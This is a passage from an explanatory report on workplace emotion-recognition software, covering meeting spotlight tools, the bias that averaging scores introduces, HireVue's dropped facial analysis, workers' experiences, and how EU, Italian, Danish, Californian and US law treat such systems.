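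Giving every face equal exposure avoids this problem because it doesn't require a score. It would be the better default when software can't tell whether a person with a still face is interested or bored, though it gives the presenter less help.

### Which remedies work?

With seven listeners and 15-second windows, a rotation would show each person once every 105 seconds, so the presenter would miss many reactions. Random selection was the closest thing to a rotation in the trial, and presenters rated it worse than the bot on several measures and worse than the standard screen on personal connection. If presenters also dislike a rotation, they may soon stop using it, even though it is fair.

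As a compromise, the software could guarantee each listener a minimum share by using every other window for a rotation and the rest for the highest score. Ana would average the same 28% as with half the windows random. Over 20 windows, the ten used for rotation would be enough to show all seven listeners, whereas with ten random windows each of Ana's colleagues has about an 8% chance of never appearing.

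Singh and Joachims provide a general method for calculating such compromises. It searches for the probabilities that make a ranking as useful as possible to the viewer while meeting a fairness rule, then draws rankings at random using those probabilities. For a single spotlight with a minimum share of time per person, everyone gets the minimum, and the remaining time goes to whoever seems most useful to show.

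For small meetings, the simplest remedy may be a larger display. In the survey, about 41% of online presentations had an audience of five to ten, and a screen can often hold that many faces if the slides leave room. The case for having software choose faces is stronger with 50 listeners, but many of them will have their cameras off. Only 45% of respondents said they would consider turning on their camera for an audience of more than 50, compared with almost 85% for fewer than five.

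**Voluntary reactions** avoid the need to read faces. In Zoom, participants can put an icon beside their name, so Ben can show that he agrees without moving his face. The host sees how many people have chosen each icon, according to Illinois State University's *Nonverbal Feedback During Zoom Meetings*. *Exploring the Effects of Audience Visibility on Presenters and Attendees* (Marlow, Wiese and Avrahami, 2017) concluded that presenters and listeners may learn more about engagement from chat than from webcams. However, outgoing people may also click and type more, and Murali and colleagues note that absorbed listeners can forget to send feedback.

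Group summaries limit how much any one person can influence the display. If the software averages seven scores, Ana's extra standard deviation raises the average by only a seventh of a standard deviation. A count such as "four of seven nodded" limits her influence further, because she counts once however hard she nods. *CalmResponses* describes a system that shows speakers the audience's combined gaze and nods. Speakers used fewer filler words with the gaze display and rated themselves higher with the nodding display, and listeners did not find the system very invasive. Marino (2022) tested a visual display of a group's expressions, and some of the 20 people who used it in live presentations felt emotionally aligned with their audience.

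*NoticeLight* (2025) combines a summary with voluntary signals for meetings with both in-person and remote participants. Remote participants can press a button to agree, and a device in the room turns their combined signals into a moving wave. People in the room can see how much agreement there is but can't trace it to anyone. However, any such summary can hide a single listener who is lost.

Opt-outs need careful design. If Ben refuses analysis and the software then has no score for him, it will never spotlight him. A fairer system would keep him in the rotation and show his video without analysing it. Murali and colleagues recommend that the presenter should have to switch the tool on and the audience should have to accept it. They also suggest an option like "sitting in the back of the room" for people who prefer to take part less visibly.

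Turning off the camera is the most complete way to opt out, but it can damage a person's reputation. In *Turning the Camera Off in Virtual Interactions Can Harm the Reputation*, Stavrova, Ren and Evans (2025) randomly assigned 177 students to keep their cameras on or off during group tasks on Zoom. Students with their cameras off felt about as engaged as the others, but group members rated them about half a standard deviation less engaged and saw them as less honest and trustworthy. In groups where only some cameras were on, students with cameras on received 2.8 times as many nominations for leader as those with cameras off.

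An assistant had explained the camera rules to each group, so the raters had reason to know that participants had not chosen whether to be on camera. In a real meeting, where people choose for themselves, colleagues may draw even stronger conclusions. But the students were mostly strangers working together for half an hour, and people who know each other well may care less. An employee who stays visible but declines analysis might avoid most of this disadvantage, as long as the software does not reveal the refusal.

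### What has come since?

Microsoft obtained a US patent on the idea in January 2025, titled *Highlighting expressive participants in an online meeting* (Hernandez Rivera, McDuff and colleagues, 2025). Its inventors include all six people who wrote the 2021 study. The European Patent Office's *Highlighting Expressive Participants in an Online Meeting* (2024) records an application with the same description. In both, a server determines which types of reaction the listeners are having and shows the presenter some of their faces.

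With Spotlight in Teams, by contrast, an organiser or presenter picks up to seven people by hand for everyone in the meeting to see, according to Microsoft's help page. A human choice can be unfair too, but colleagues can see who made it and ask for a change.

Other systems replace the face with a symbol. *Automatic detection and emoji-based communication of non-verbal cues during online presentations*, a thesis from TU Wien, describes a prototype that detects engagement and confusion and sends the presenter emojis. In a simulated presentation with 13 participants, listeners found this more comfortable than sharing their video. But unlike AffectiveSpotlight, the prototype labels listeners' reactions, and the presenter can't see a listener's face to check whether a "confused" emoji is accurate.

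Two recent trials instead showed the software's results only to the person whose face it analysed. Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings*, gave 18 office workers a sidebar that detected their smiles, nods, gaze and posture. Each used it with feedback in at least ten real meetings. The software processed everything on the worker's own computer and avoided judging whether a smile was good or bad. In interviews, participants said it made them more aware of their behaviour, though its usefulness depended on the type of meeting.

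Park and colleagues tested a tool that overlaid comic-style drawings on people's own video to hint at how others might interpret their expressions. Thirteen workers each used it in five meetings. They felt better able to notice when their expressions conveyed something they didn't intend, and found the tool most useful when the stakes were high.

Private feedback can't remove a colleague from the screen, and users who know they frown when concentrating can ignore a wrong hint. But reserved people still have to work at looking more responsive. Chow and colleagues found a tension between authentic and inauthentic expression, and some participants valued being imperfect because it seemed more human. Both trials relied on users' self-reports, so neither shows whether colleagues understood the users any better.

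## What happens when employers judge people by emotion scores?

Employers who judge people by emotion scores have to rely on summaries, because nobody can read tens of thousands of scores from a single meeting. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed a call-centre worker whose employer analysed employees' webcam recordings. A colleague's performance review combined emotion-tracking totals with other data and suggested that the colleague was unhappy in the job. Managers then began to doubt whether they were "up to the role".

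### How does a face become a rating?

A product might turn a face into a rating in these steps:

1. The software gives every video frame a probability for each expression label.
2. The product averages these probabilities over a call or a month.
3. It gives the average a new name, such as "engagement" or "positivity". A claim about how a face looked is now a claim about someone's attitude.
4. It ranks the staff or sorts them into tiers.
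5. A manager reads the ranking without seeing how often the original labels were wrong.

Averaging emotion scores makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally engaged, and a perfect measure would give both of them 60 out of 100. The product scores each five-minute block of a call. Random errors, from a passing shadow or a mouth in mid-word, move each score up or down with a standard deviation of 12 points. The product also scores Ben four points too low in every block because his face is still, while Ana's scores have no consistent error.

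Averaging over n independent blocks, like averaging over n people, divides the random error by the square root of n but doesn't change Ben's four points.

| Time averaged | Blocks | Random error (standard deviation) | Ben's fixed error | Chance that Ben ranks below Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 12.0 | −4 | 59% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3.5 | −4 | 79% |
| 4 hours | 48 | 1.7 | −4 | 95% |
| 20 hours | 240 | 0.8 | −4 | over 99.9% |

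Since Ana and Ben are equally engaged, the last column should be 50% in every row. Instead, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. A manager who sees Ben ranked below Ana month after month may take the consistency as proof that Ben is less engaged, and a ranking doesn't show that their scores differ by only four points.

A low brow, a badly placed camera or one of the group differences described earlier would have the same effect. The work itself can also have this effect. If Ben always handles complaints and Ana handles renewals, his calls will contain more tense moments, and averaging his scores won't correct for that.

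### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells software for recorded job interviews, in which candidates answer a fixed set of questions on video. By early 2021 it had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers, according to *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, an article from SHRM, an association for human resources staff. Until March 2020, its automated assessments could also use facial movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow. Employers generally saw candidates grouped into tiers based on the software's estimate of how likely they were to succeed in the job.

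This goes a step further than reading emotions, because the software used the face to help predict job performance. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. As EPIC's *In re HireVue* explains, the complaint made two main allegations:

- **Deception.** HireVue denied using facial recognition. EPIC argued that the FTC's definition covers software that analyses a face to predict expression or emotion, even if it doesn't identify the person.
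- **Unfairness.** HireVue had not shown that its secret algorithms could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence". Candidates could not see their scores or the factors behind them, and had no real way to challenge them.

HireVue said it had done nothing illegal.

According to the company, facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score, which is enough to affect who gets an interview. Suppose facial expressions count for 20% and language for the rest, and an employer interviews only candidates who score at least 70. A candidate who gets 74 for language and 50 for facial expressions scores 69.2 overall (0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 50) and is rejected, but would have got an interview based on language alone.

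HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. EPIC (2021) linked the decision to its own complaint and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue said its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said this contribution wasn't worth the concern about bias.

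Those figures are consistent with the 10% to 30% because they measure different things. A smile can count towards a score and still add almost nothing to the prediction if the candidate's words already provide the same information. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". The figures are HireVue's own, but the company had little reason to understate the value of a feature it had been selling.

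The number of people affected is uncertain. Parker told Kahn that only about 20% of customers used automated predictions, which would be roughly 140 of the 700, while the rest had people review the videos. An audit that HireVue published is poor evidence that the facial analysis was fair. The auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it examined only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and HireVue published the results ten months after it stopped analysing faces.

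### What do video-interview firms do now?

Hirevue's main AI-scored interviews use only a transcript of what candidates say. One model converts speech to text, a second analyses the language and a third scores it for skills such as communication or problem solving. The company states that the models do not use facial expressions, eye movements or accents. Candidates can ask for a person to score their answers instead, and everyone assessed receives a feedback report. Employers set the thresholds and name the tiers.

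Hirevue reports a correlation of 0.69 between its scores and those of expert raters, across 99,411 answers. Like a benchmark for expression labels, this measures agreement with human judges, so it doesn't show how well people with high scores later did their jobs.

Dropping facial analysis also doesn't remove every error tied to a person's characteristics. The 2021 audit found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the software had difficulty scoring. HireVue says its English transcription gets fewer than 10% of words wrong on average, but the rate could be much higher for someone with unusual speech. According to The Decoder, the American Civil Liberties Union has alleged that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims.

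SHRM's *Employers fear using AI candidate assessments* reports that other vendors have also removed facial recognition and vocal intonation from candidate assessments and now evaluate word choice. It also cites a survey of 1,600 human resources professionals by SHL, a talent management company, in which only 12% said they used AI-based assessments in hiring.

Imentiv AI still advertises emotion analysis for hiring, and Retorio, a Munich company, applies AI to video interviews. According to Scientific American, Retorio's customer Airtame had candidates record 60-second answers to two or three questions. Airtame adopted the system partly out of concern that hiring often depended on whether an interviewer personally liked someone.

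Recent research does not show that facial analysis would solve that problem. *AI Augmented Recruitment Interviews* describes a prototype that tracked facial movements in 75 people under recruitment-like conditions. Its results agreed with one expert's ratings 85% of the time for emotion and 80% for stress. With only one expert, the software may have matched that person's rating habits. The researchers claim only that the method is feasible, not that it helps employers choose good employees.

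### Smiles, calls and presentations

Employees and labour groups have documented most of the known uses in service work, while vendors make most of the claims about benefits. One customer service worker interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues said that software monitored her calls and video conversations in real time and sent her messages such as "we need you to smile more" if it judged that she wasn't "perky enough". A teacher said that her employer analysed her face and voice during online lessons as part of her performance metrics. Managers told teachers that they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired.

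Smile scoring is the easiest of these uses to defend on accuracy, because software recognises smiles more accurately than other expressions and employers can use the score without knowing what staff felt. But the employer also has to show that smiling improves the service. HireVue found a link between facial movements and performance in some customer-facing jobs, but nonverbal data added only 4% to its predictions for those jobs. A smile score would also penalise someone with facial palsy for a movement they can't make.

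In call centres, AI systems record and grade calls and can prompt workers mid-call to sound happier or more empathetic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Employers who use such systems, whether for voices or faces, can mistake a measurement for the quality of the work. This happened with keyboard monitoring at UnitedHealth, which marked down social workers for not typing while they talked to patients, according to The Decoder.

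Employers could also rate presenters by their audience's facial expressions. Rößler, Sun and Gloor tested this idea in *Reducing Videoconferencing Fatigue through Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), using a university seminar held on Zoom with 35 students in eight teams. They took one image per second from recordings of 41 presentations, and software labelled each visible face with one of six expressions. After each talk, the audience rated it from 1 to 5.

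| What the software measured | Correlation with the audience's rating |
|---|---|
| How much audience happiness rose and fell | 0.73 |
| Share of happy faces in the audience | 0.55 |
| Share of fearful faces in the audience | 0.38 |
| Happiness of the speaker | 0.35 |
| Share of neutral faces in the audience | −0.44 |

The highest correlation is strong, and the ratings came from the same people whose faces the software analysed. But the true correlation may be weaker. The same eight teams presented repeatedly, so the 41 talks were not independent. The researchers also tested about two dozen measures and did not check the best ones on new presentations.

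The emotion labels are harder to accept. Rößler and colleagues suggest that neutral faces probably indicate boredom, but they did not ask listeners whether they were bored. "Fear" was associated with better ratings, which is hard to explain if students were afraid of a project update. The software correctly identified only 64% of fearful faces in its own test, and some of this "fear" may have been surprise or concentration. A mislabeled measure can still predict ratings, but a manager who relies on the label will misunderstand what it measures.

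Rößler and colleagues do not claim that changing the audience's expressions would improve a presentation. A funny talk may get both smiles and high marks, but a presenter who clearly explains job cuts should not get a low performance rating because nobody smiled. An employer would also need to compare presenters who had similar audiences. If Ben always presents to reserved engineers and Ana to a lively sales team, averaging each presenter's scores over 20 talks will not remove the effect of their different audiences.

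### The effort of looking cheerful

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for producing or suppressing feelings to show the emotion a job requires. Employees did this long before emotion recognition software existed, and Roemmich and colleagues examined what changes when software monitors their emotions.

In 2021, researchers interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used software to infer emotions or other inner states. The other nine imagined that their employer had added such software to monitoring they already experienced. The study covers voice and text analysis as well as faces. It relies on what the workers said, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

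The workers described controlling their expressions to meet their employer's expectations and to keep their real feelings private. The teacher tried to control her face and voice so the software would not reveal her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. When people do this, their emotion scores partly measure the expressions they put on for the camera.

Some workers may have to make more of this effort than others. Two Black women in the study said software monitored them while they had to stay positive with racist customers or patients. Even if their employers applied the same standard to everyone, these women had to work harder to meet it.

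Accurate software could do harm too. A healthcare aide said a colleague felt forced to disclose her pregnancy after their employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. The employer told the colleague to improve or quit, and she eventually left. In this second-hand account, the software may have read her emotions correctly. One manager in the study thought emotion data could help an employer "build a case" against someone it already wanted to dismiss.

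Asking for consent did little to protect staff at the call centre with the webcams. They believed they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign the employer's consent form. The worker said one colleague who would not sign had to leave.

### What do people expect from it?

A larger study, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, gives some idea of public opinion. The researchers analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers added the other 106, who were people of colour, people from gender minorities or people with experience of mental illness, so that their views would not be overlooked.

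Participants rated how comfortable they would be with 14 uses of the technology, such as detecting mental illness early. They then described any benefits and risks in their own words. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. The table shows how many participants raised each of the other main points.

| Expected effect | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **Harms** | |
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
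| Inaccurate readings | 36.0% |
| Unfair decisions, such as dismissal or a denied promotion | 33.4% |
| Bias against marginalised groups | 15.9% |
| Worse performance at work | 8.1% |
| **Benefits** | |
| More support and awareness of health conditions | 30.6% |
| Earlier detection of illness | 15.9% |
| Help with performance or workload | 15.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% |
| Less biased decisions | 3.0% |

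These percentages count only people who brought up a point themselves. For example, 8.1% mentioned worse performance, but more might have agreed if asked directly. The opening scenarios described beneficial uses, which may have prompted people to mention benefits. Because of the extra participants, the percentages also don't represent the whole US population.

About 7.6% of participants said they would change their behaviour to suit the software, and 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting. One disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", even when alone in the office, and to become less productive as a result.

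Other surveys also found discomfort. Roemmich and colleagues cite one on video analytics by Zhang et al. (a different team from the one that tested 20 general models). People were less willing to accept software that detects employees' moods to predict productivity than the average use in the survey.

Evidence of effects on actual workers still comes mostly from their own accounts. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, workers report that emotional surveillance makes them anxious and distracted, partly because they try to make the system read them favourably, and that their performance suffers. This is plausible, but neither Roemmich and colleagues nor Corvite and colleagues measured stress, output or resignations before and after an employer introduced the software. A better test would introduce it in randomly chosen teams and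 compare their stress, output and resignations with those of other teams. It could also check vendors' claims that the software raises productivity, which Roemmich and colleagues consider scientifically unproven.

### Could it help workers?

Safety is the strongest argument for some kinds of face monitoring. A production supervisor told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery. Fatigue has visible signs, such as closing eyes, and employers have a clear reason to act on them. The supervisor still worried that software would misread her face, because people often thought she looked upset when she was happy.

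Predicting violence from anger is much less promising. Suppose 10 of 100,000 employees are dangerous, and software flags nine of them along with 1% of everyone else. Even software this accurate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged employees would be dangerous. Real software would probably do worse, since most angry people are not violent.

**Wellbeing support** attracted the most interest in Corvite and colleagues' survey, but participants often said it would depend on a caring employer. One hoped that a system could reveal burnout and lead to a lighter workload. The software would first have to recognise burnout, and the weak results of the phone study described earlier are discouraging. An employer could learn more by surveying staff about their workload. One worker in the interviews accepted such surveys because she could choose what to answer.

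Another common claim is that software makes hiring fairer. Parker argued that it lets an employer ask thousands of candidates the same questions and evaluate them consistently. This is an advantage, since human interviewers are often inconsistent, but employers can get it from standard questions and transcripts without analyzing faces. Consistent evaluation can also be unfair, for example if an algorithm marks down every candidate with a low brow.

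**Training feedback** has some support from users' own reports in the two small trials of private meeting tools described earlier. A presenter could use Rößler and colleagues' measures to find and rewatch the moments when the audience reacted, without having to trust the emotion label.

**Self-tracking** lets people correct the software's mistakes. One participant in Corvite and colleagues' survey imagined a system that detected a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act. There is little evidence that facial analysis can do this. But if the software wrongly reports sadness, the user can ignore it, whereas an employee may never learn that the same error is in their performance review. This safeguard only works if the employer has no access to the scores and employees can switch the software off without anyone holding it against them.

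## What do the law and company policies allow?

An employer in the European Union may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. California has passed a similar ban, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Employers elsewhere must still follow general laws on privacy and discrimination. Some technology companies have also set their own limits.

### The European ban

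The EU's ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it down into four questions:

1. **Did someone sell, supply or use an AI system?** The ban applies to vendors as well as employers.
2. **Does the system infer emotions?** The Act gives examples such as anger, satisfaction and amusement, but the list is open. Calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban.
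3. **Does this happen at work or in education?** A workplace can be an office, a car or a virtual space. Contractors, trainees and volunteers have the same protection as employees.
4. **Does a medical or safety reason apply?** If so, the ban does not.

The Commission limits the ban in Article 5(1)(f) to inferences from biometric data, to match the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition elsewhere. The article doesn't mention faces, but biometric data here includes facial expressions, voices, posture and typing rhythm. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act doesn't require biometric data to identify anyone, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by showing that its software doesn't identify the people whose faces it analyzes.

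The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so the limit for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million is €700,000.

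### When is a medical or safety reason good enough?

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist autistic employees or to make work more accessible to blind or deaf people. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. The medical exception does not cover software used to detect burnout or depression among staff or to monitor their general stress levels.

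"Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could measure stress or poor concentration in someone who works with dangerous machinery, but could not use the data to judge their performance. The employer would also have to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover truck cameras that detect only driver fatigue. If the same camera also detected irritation, the employer would need to rely on the safety exception.

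### Calls, interviews, customers and training

In one example from the guidelines, an employer may not use voices and images from hybrid **video calls** to monitor a team's emotional tone, even to prevent conflict. A chart showing only the team's average mood would probably also break the ban if the software first infers each person's emotions.

The ban also covers recruitment. The Commission includes job candidates and employees on probation because the imbalance of power already exists at that stage. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes the same view in *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025), giving the example of software that analyses a candidate's face or voice to judge honesty or stress. An EU employer therefore could not use the kind of interview analysis that Imentiv AI advertises.

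**Customers** do not have this protection. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, for example to help staff cope. On a video sales call, software could legally analyse the customer's face but not the salesperson's. The Act still classes such systems as high-risk, and its ban on harmful manipulation may apply to some of them.

It is less clear whether the ban covers sales calls between businesses, because the customer is at work too. The Danish agency reasons that the ban protects people who are subordinate to the organisation concerned, which a client's buyer is not. But Article 5(1)(f) refers only to "the areas of workplace and education institutions", and a buyer's office is plainly a workplace.

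The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not cover written text, according to the Commission, because words are not biometric data. An employer could therefore analyse the wording of employees' chat messages without breaching the ban, but not how fast they type them.

Training is the most contested case. In its guidelines, the Commission would let a call centre use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if HR staff never see the results and the results can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The Act makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so the Commission is open to the criticism that it has added a third.

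The Commission could reply that the ban exists because employers have power over workers, and that private feedback gives an employer nothing to use against anyone. That policy is sensible but hard to find in the text. A company that relies on it risks a court putting the ban's wording before its purpose.

### Is a smile an emotion?

Article 5(1)(f) allows detecting an expression but not inferring an emotion from it. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera is not using emotion recognition, but it would be if it inferred that a newsreader was happy. *Forbudt brug af AI*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page summary of the ban, also says employers may register movements and facial expressions.

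The ban therefore covers software that reports that an employee is angry, but not software that reports only a lowered brow. A label such as "angry face" is harder to classify. A vendor could argue that it describes only how the face looks, since the raters who supplied the training labels never asked anyone how they felt.

That argument would probably fail. The Commission applies the ban to systems that find a person to be "showing" an angry attitude. It also says that matching a face to an emotion already programmed into the system counts as identifying that emotion. For crowd monitoring, it gives detecting many "angry faces" as an example of inferring individuals' emotions. A system is still allowed to report that someone is "smiling", although this differs little from reporting that the person "looks happy", which probably isn't allowed.

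The distinction also leaves a gap. Software that infers an employee is unhappy from the lack of a smile is doing emotion recognition. But if the software only counts smiles and the employer requires 20 per shift, neither infers anything about anyone's feelings. The quota might therefore fall outside the ban, even though an employee with facial palsy could never meet it.

### Would the ban cover an unlabelled spotlight?

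AffectiveSpotlight, a Microsoft research bot, showed presenters the faces of their most reactive listeners without emotion words. If an EU employer used it in staff meetings, the employer would be using an AI system on biometric data in a virtual workplace, with no medical or safety reason. Whether the law allowed this would then depend on whether the bot infers emotions.

There is a strong argument that Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act covers the bot, because the ban applies to what a system infers, even if it doesn't display the result. The bot calculates probabilities of happiness, surprise and sadness for every listener and treats a furrowed brow as a sign of confusion. Confusion isn't among the Act's examples of emotions, but the European Commission also applies the ban to software that measures employees' boredom or students' interest.

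The employer could argue that the bot only picks out visible movements and leaves the presenter to decide what they mean. In a relevant fictional case from the Danish guidance, a company uses cameras in its meeting rooms to analyse employees' faces and voices, to see which presentations get the most positive response and which employees lack enthusiasm. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen concludes that this is illegal. It would have been legal if the system had only counted each employee's smiles, without inferring that a smiling employee was enthusiastic or engaged.

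By that standard, the bot as Microsoft built it would probably be illegal in an EU staff meeting. A version that counted nods and showed whoever nodded most would be easier to defend. But if the vendor sold it as a way to find engaged listeners, a regulator could argue that counting nods amounts to inferring engagement. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss software that ranks people by their expressions without naming an emotion, so the question remains unsettled. Showing each face in turn avoids the problem because it doesn't involve analysing anyone.

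### What have regulators done so far?

The best-documented case involves written messages rather than faces. *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), a decision by Italy's data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali), concerns Myndoor, a start-up whose plug-in estimates stress from what employees write in Slack and Teams. Employees choose whether to use it. Their employer can't see individual results but could request a weekly report on overall stress if at least ten people were using the plug-in. Only one company had received such a report.

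The Garante warned Myndoor that giving these reports to employers would probably break data protection law. Its main reason was that Italian law forbids employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job, including employees' emotional states. It did not impose a fine, because it lacked evidence that a violation had already occurred, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026).

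A minimum of ten users doesn't guarantee anonymity. Suppose 11 employees use a plug-in and their average stress score is 40 out of 100, a total of 440. One leaves the company, and the next week's average for the remaining ten is 37, a total of 370. If nobody else's score has changed, an employer who knows how many people use the plug-in can work out that the person who left scored 70. The Garante warned, without giving this example, that some employers might be able to identify the people behind the aggregate figures.

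The Garante also cited Article 5(1)(f) to support its conclusion, although the Commission considers text analysis outside that ban. A vendor therefore can't be sure that every authority will follow the Commission's guidelines. The decision also shows that group summaries may be illegal if they reveal how an employer's staff feel, even though they can be fairer than singling out individuals.

In Denmark, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing. The choice of telemarketing doesn't establish that the inspections covered emotion recognition, although such firms would be an obvious place to look for software that monitors employees' voices. The agency is also responsible for the bans on manipulation, exploitation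 of vulnerable people, social scoring and untargeted collection of facial images, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, and a telemarketer could break several of these. Completing an inspection also doesn't mean that the agency found a violation or cleared anyone.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a website that tracks the state's legislation. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees either to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of an employee's nervous system.

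The Californian ban is broader than the European one in one respect. It defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects data about employees, including their communications, by means other than direct observation by a person. The ban therefore applies to software that infers emotions from chat messages as well as from faces and voices.

The law is narrower in other respects. It applies to employers but not to vendors, who can still sell the software. It protects only employees, whom it defines as people "employed by an employer". Job applicants do not fit that definition, so the law does not appear to stop an employer from analysing their faces in a video interview. It would cover an existing employee who applies for a promotion.

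Earlier drafts went much further. They would have banned tools that infer religious beliefs or disability status, with some exceptions, and restricted facial recognition. Several would also have let employees sue, but the legislature later removed that provision.

One of the enacted law's two exemptions lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which the law doesn't define. The Commission says that safety excludes the protection of property and that the employer must look for a less intrusive method, but the law contains neither limit. A company could try to justify monitoring its staff for anger as a way to prevent violence, even though such software would produce far more false alarms than real warnings.

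The other exemption is for developing aircraft, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only if a federal law, regulation or binding contract covers the work and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with it.

The table compares the Commission's reading of the EU ban with the wording of AB 1883.

| Use of the software | European Union | California from January 2027 |
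|---|---|---|
| Inferring employees' emotions from video calls | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring employees' emotions from chat messages | Outside the ban | Banned |
| Inferring job applicants' emotions | Banned | Apparently not covered |
| Inferring customers' emotions | Outside the ban, but high-risk | Not covered |
| Counting smiles and inferring nothing | Outside the ban | Apparently outside the ban |
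| Detecting driver fatigue | Outside the ban | Allowed for safety |
| Private training feedback | Allowed with conditions | No specific exemption |

The penalty in California is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. For an employer that monitors 200 employees on 250 working days, the maximum would be $100,000 if violations were counted once per employee, or $25 million if they were counted once per employee per day.

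The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can also ask a court to stop the monitoring and to award punitive damages and legal fees. A penalty may go to the affected employee.

### Discrimination and disability law

Where no ban applies, an employee or applicant may still be able to challenge the software as discriminatory. US federal law prohibits some practices that disadvantage people of a particular race or sex, even when the employer didn't intend the harm. The employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

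As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a disadvantage if it is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants whose "positivity" score exceeds a threshold. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 75%, which is below 80%. The employer would then need to show that the score measures something the job requires, which is difficult when the software cannot reliably tell what people feel.

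The federal government is now less likely to bring these cases, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unintended effects. Workers can still bring them, but they may not know that the software scored them, let alone how it scored other groups.

Disability law addresses many of these errors better because it doesn't depend on group averages. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a test that screens out someone because of a disability unless the test is job-related and necessary. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations. An employee with facial palsy could ask for an assessment that ignores smiling, without proving that the software disadvantages people with facial palsy in general. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires employers to make reasonable adjustments.

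California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, give job applicants some of the protection that AB 1883 does not. They apply existing discrimination law to hiring software and mention the analysis of facial expressions in online interviews. They do not ban this analysis, so an applicant would still have to show that it was discriminatory.

None of these laws helps everyone the software misjudges. Ben, the employee whose face stays still when he is interested, has no disability, and being reserved is not a protected characteristic. Someone with undiagnosed Parkinson's disease has a disability but doesn't yet know to ask for an accommodation. A ban protects both of them, and neither has to explain why their face shows little expression.

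### The UK's warning and Microsoft's withdrawal

Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against technologies that analyse emotions from signs such as facial movements, gaze and heartbeats. It said these technologies might not work yet, "or indeed ever", and could discriminate against people. It also said it had not yet seen any emotion AI that met data protection requirements.

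The warning did not change the law, so an employer that uses such software must still have a lawful basis for processing the data and must process it fairly. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing.

Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion about its own product four months earlier. On 21 June 2022 it stopped offering emotion recognition in its Azure Face service to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether results held across regions and groups of people. It kept the technology for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

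A company can restrict facial analysis much faster than a legislature can, but it can also reverse that decision, and its competitors need not follow. Some vendors still sell facial analysis for job interviews even though HireVue dropped it, and Microsoft itself later patented its meeting spotlight.

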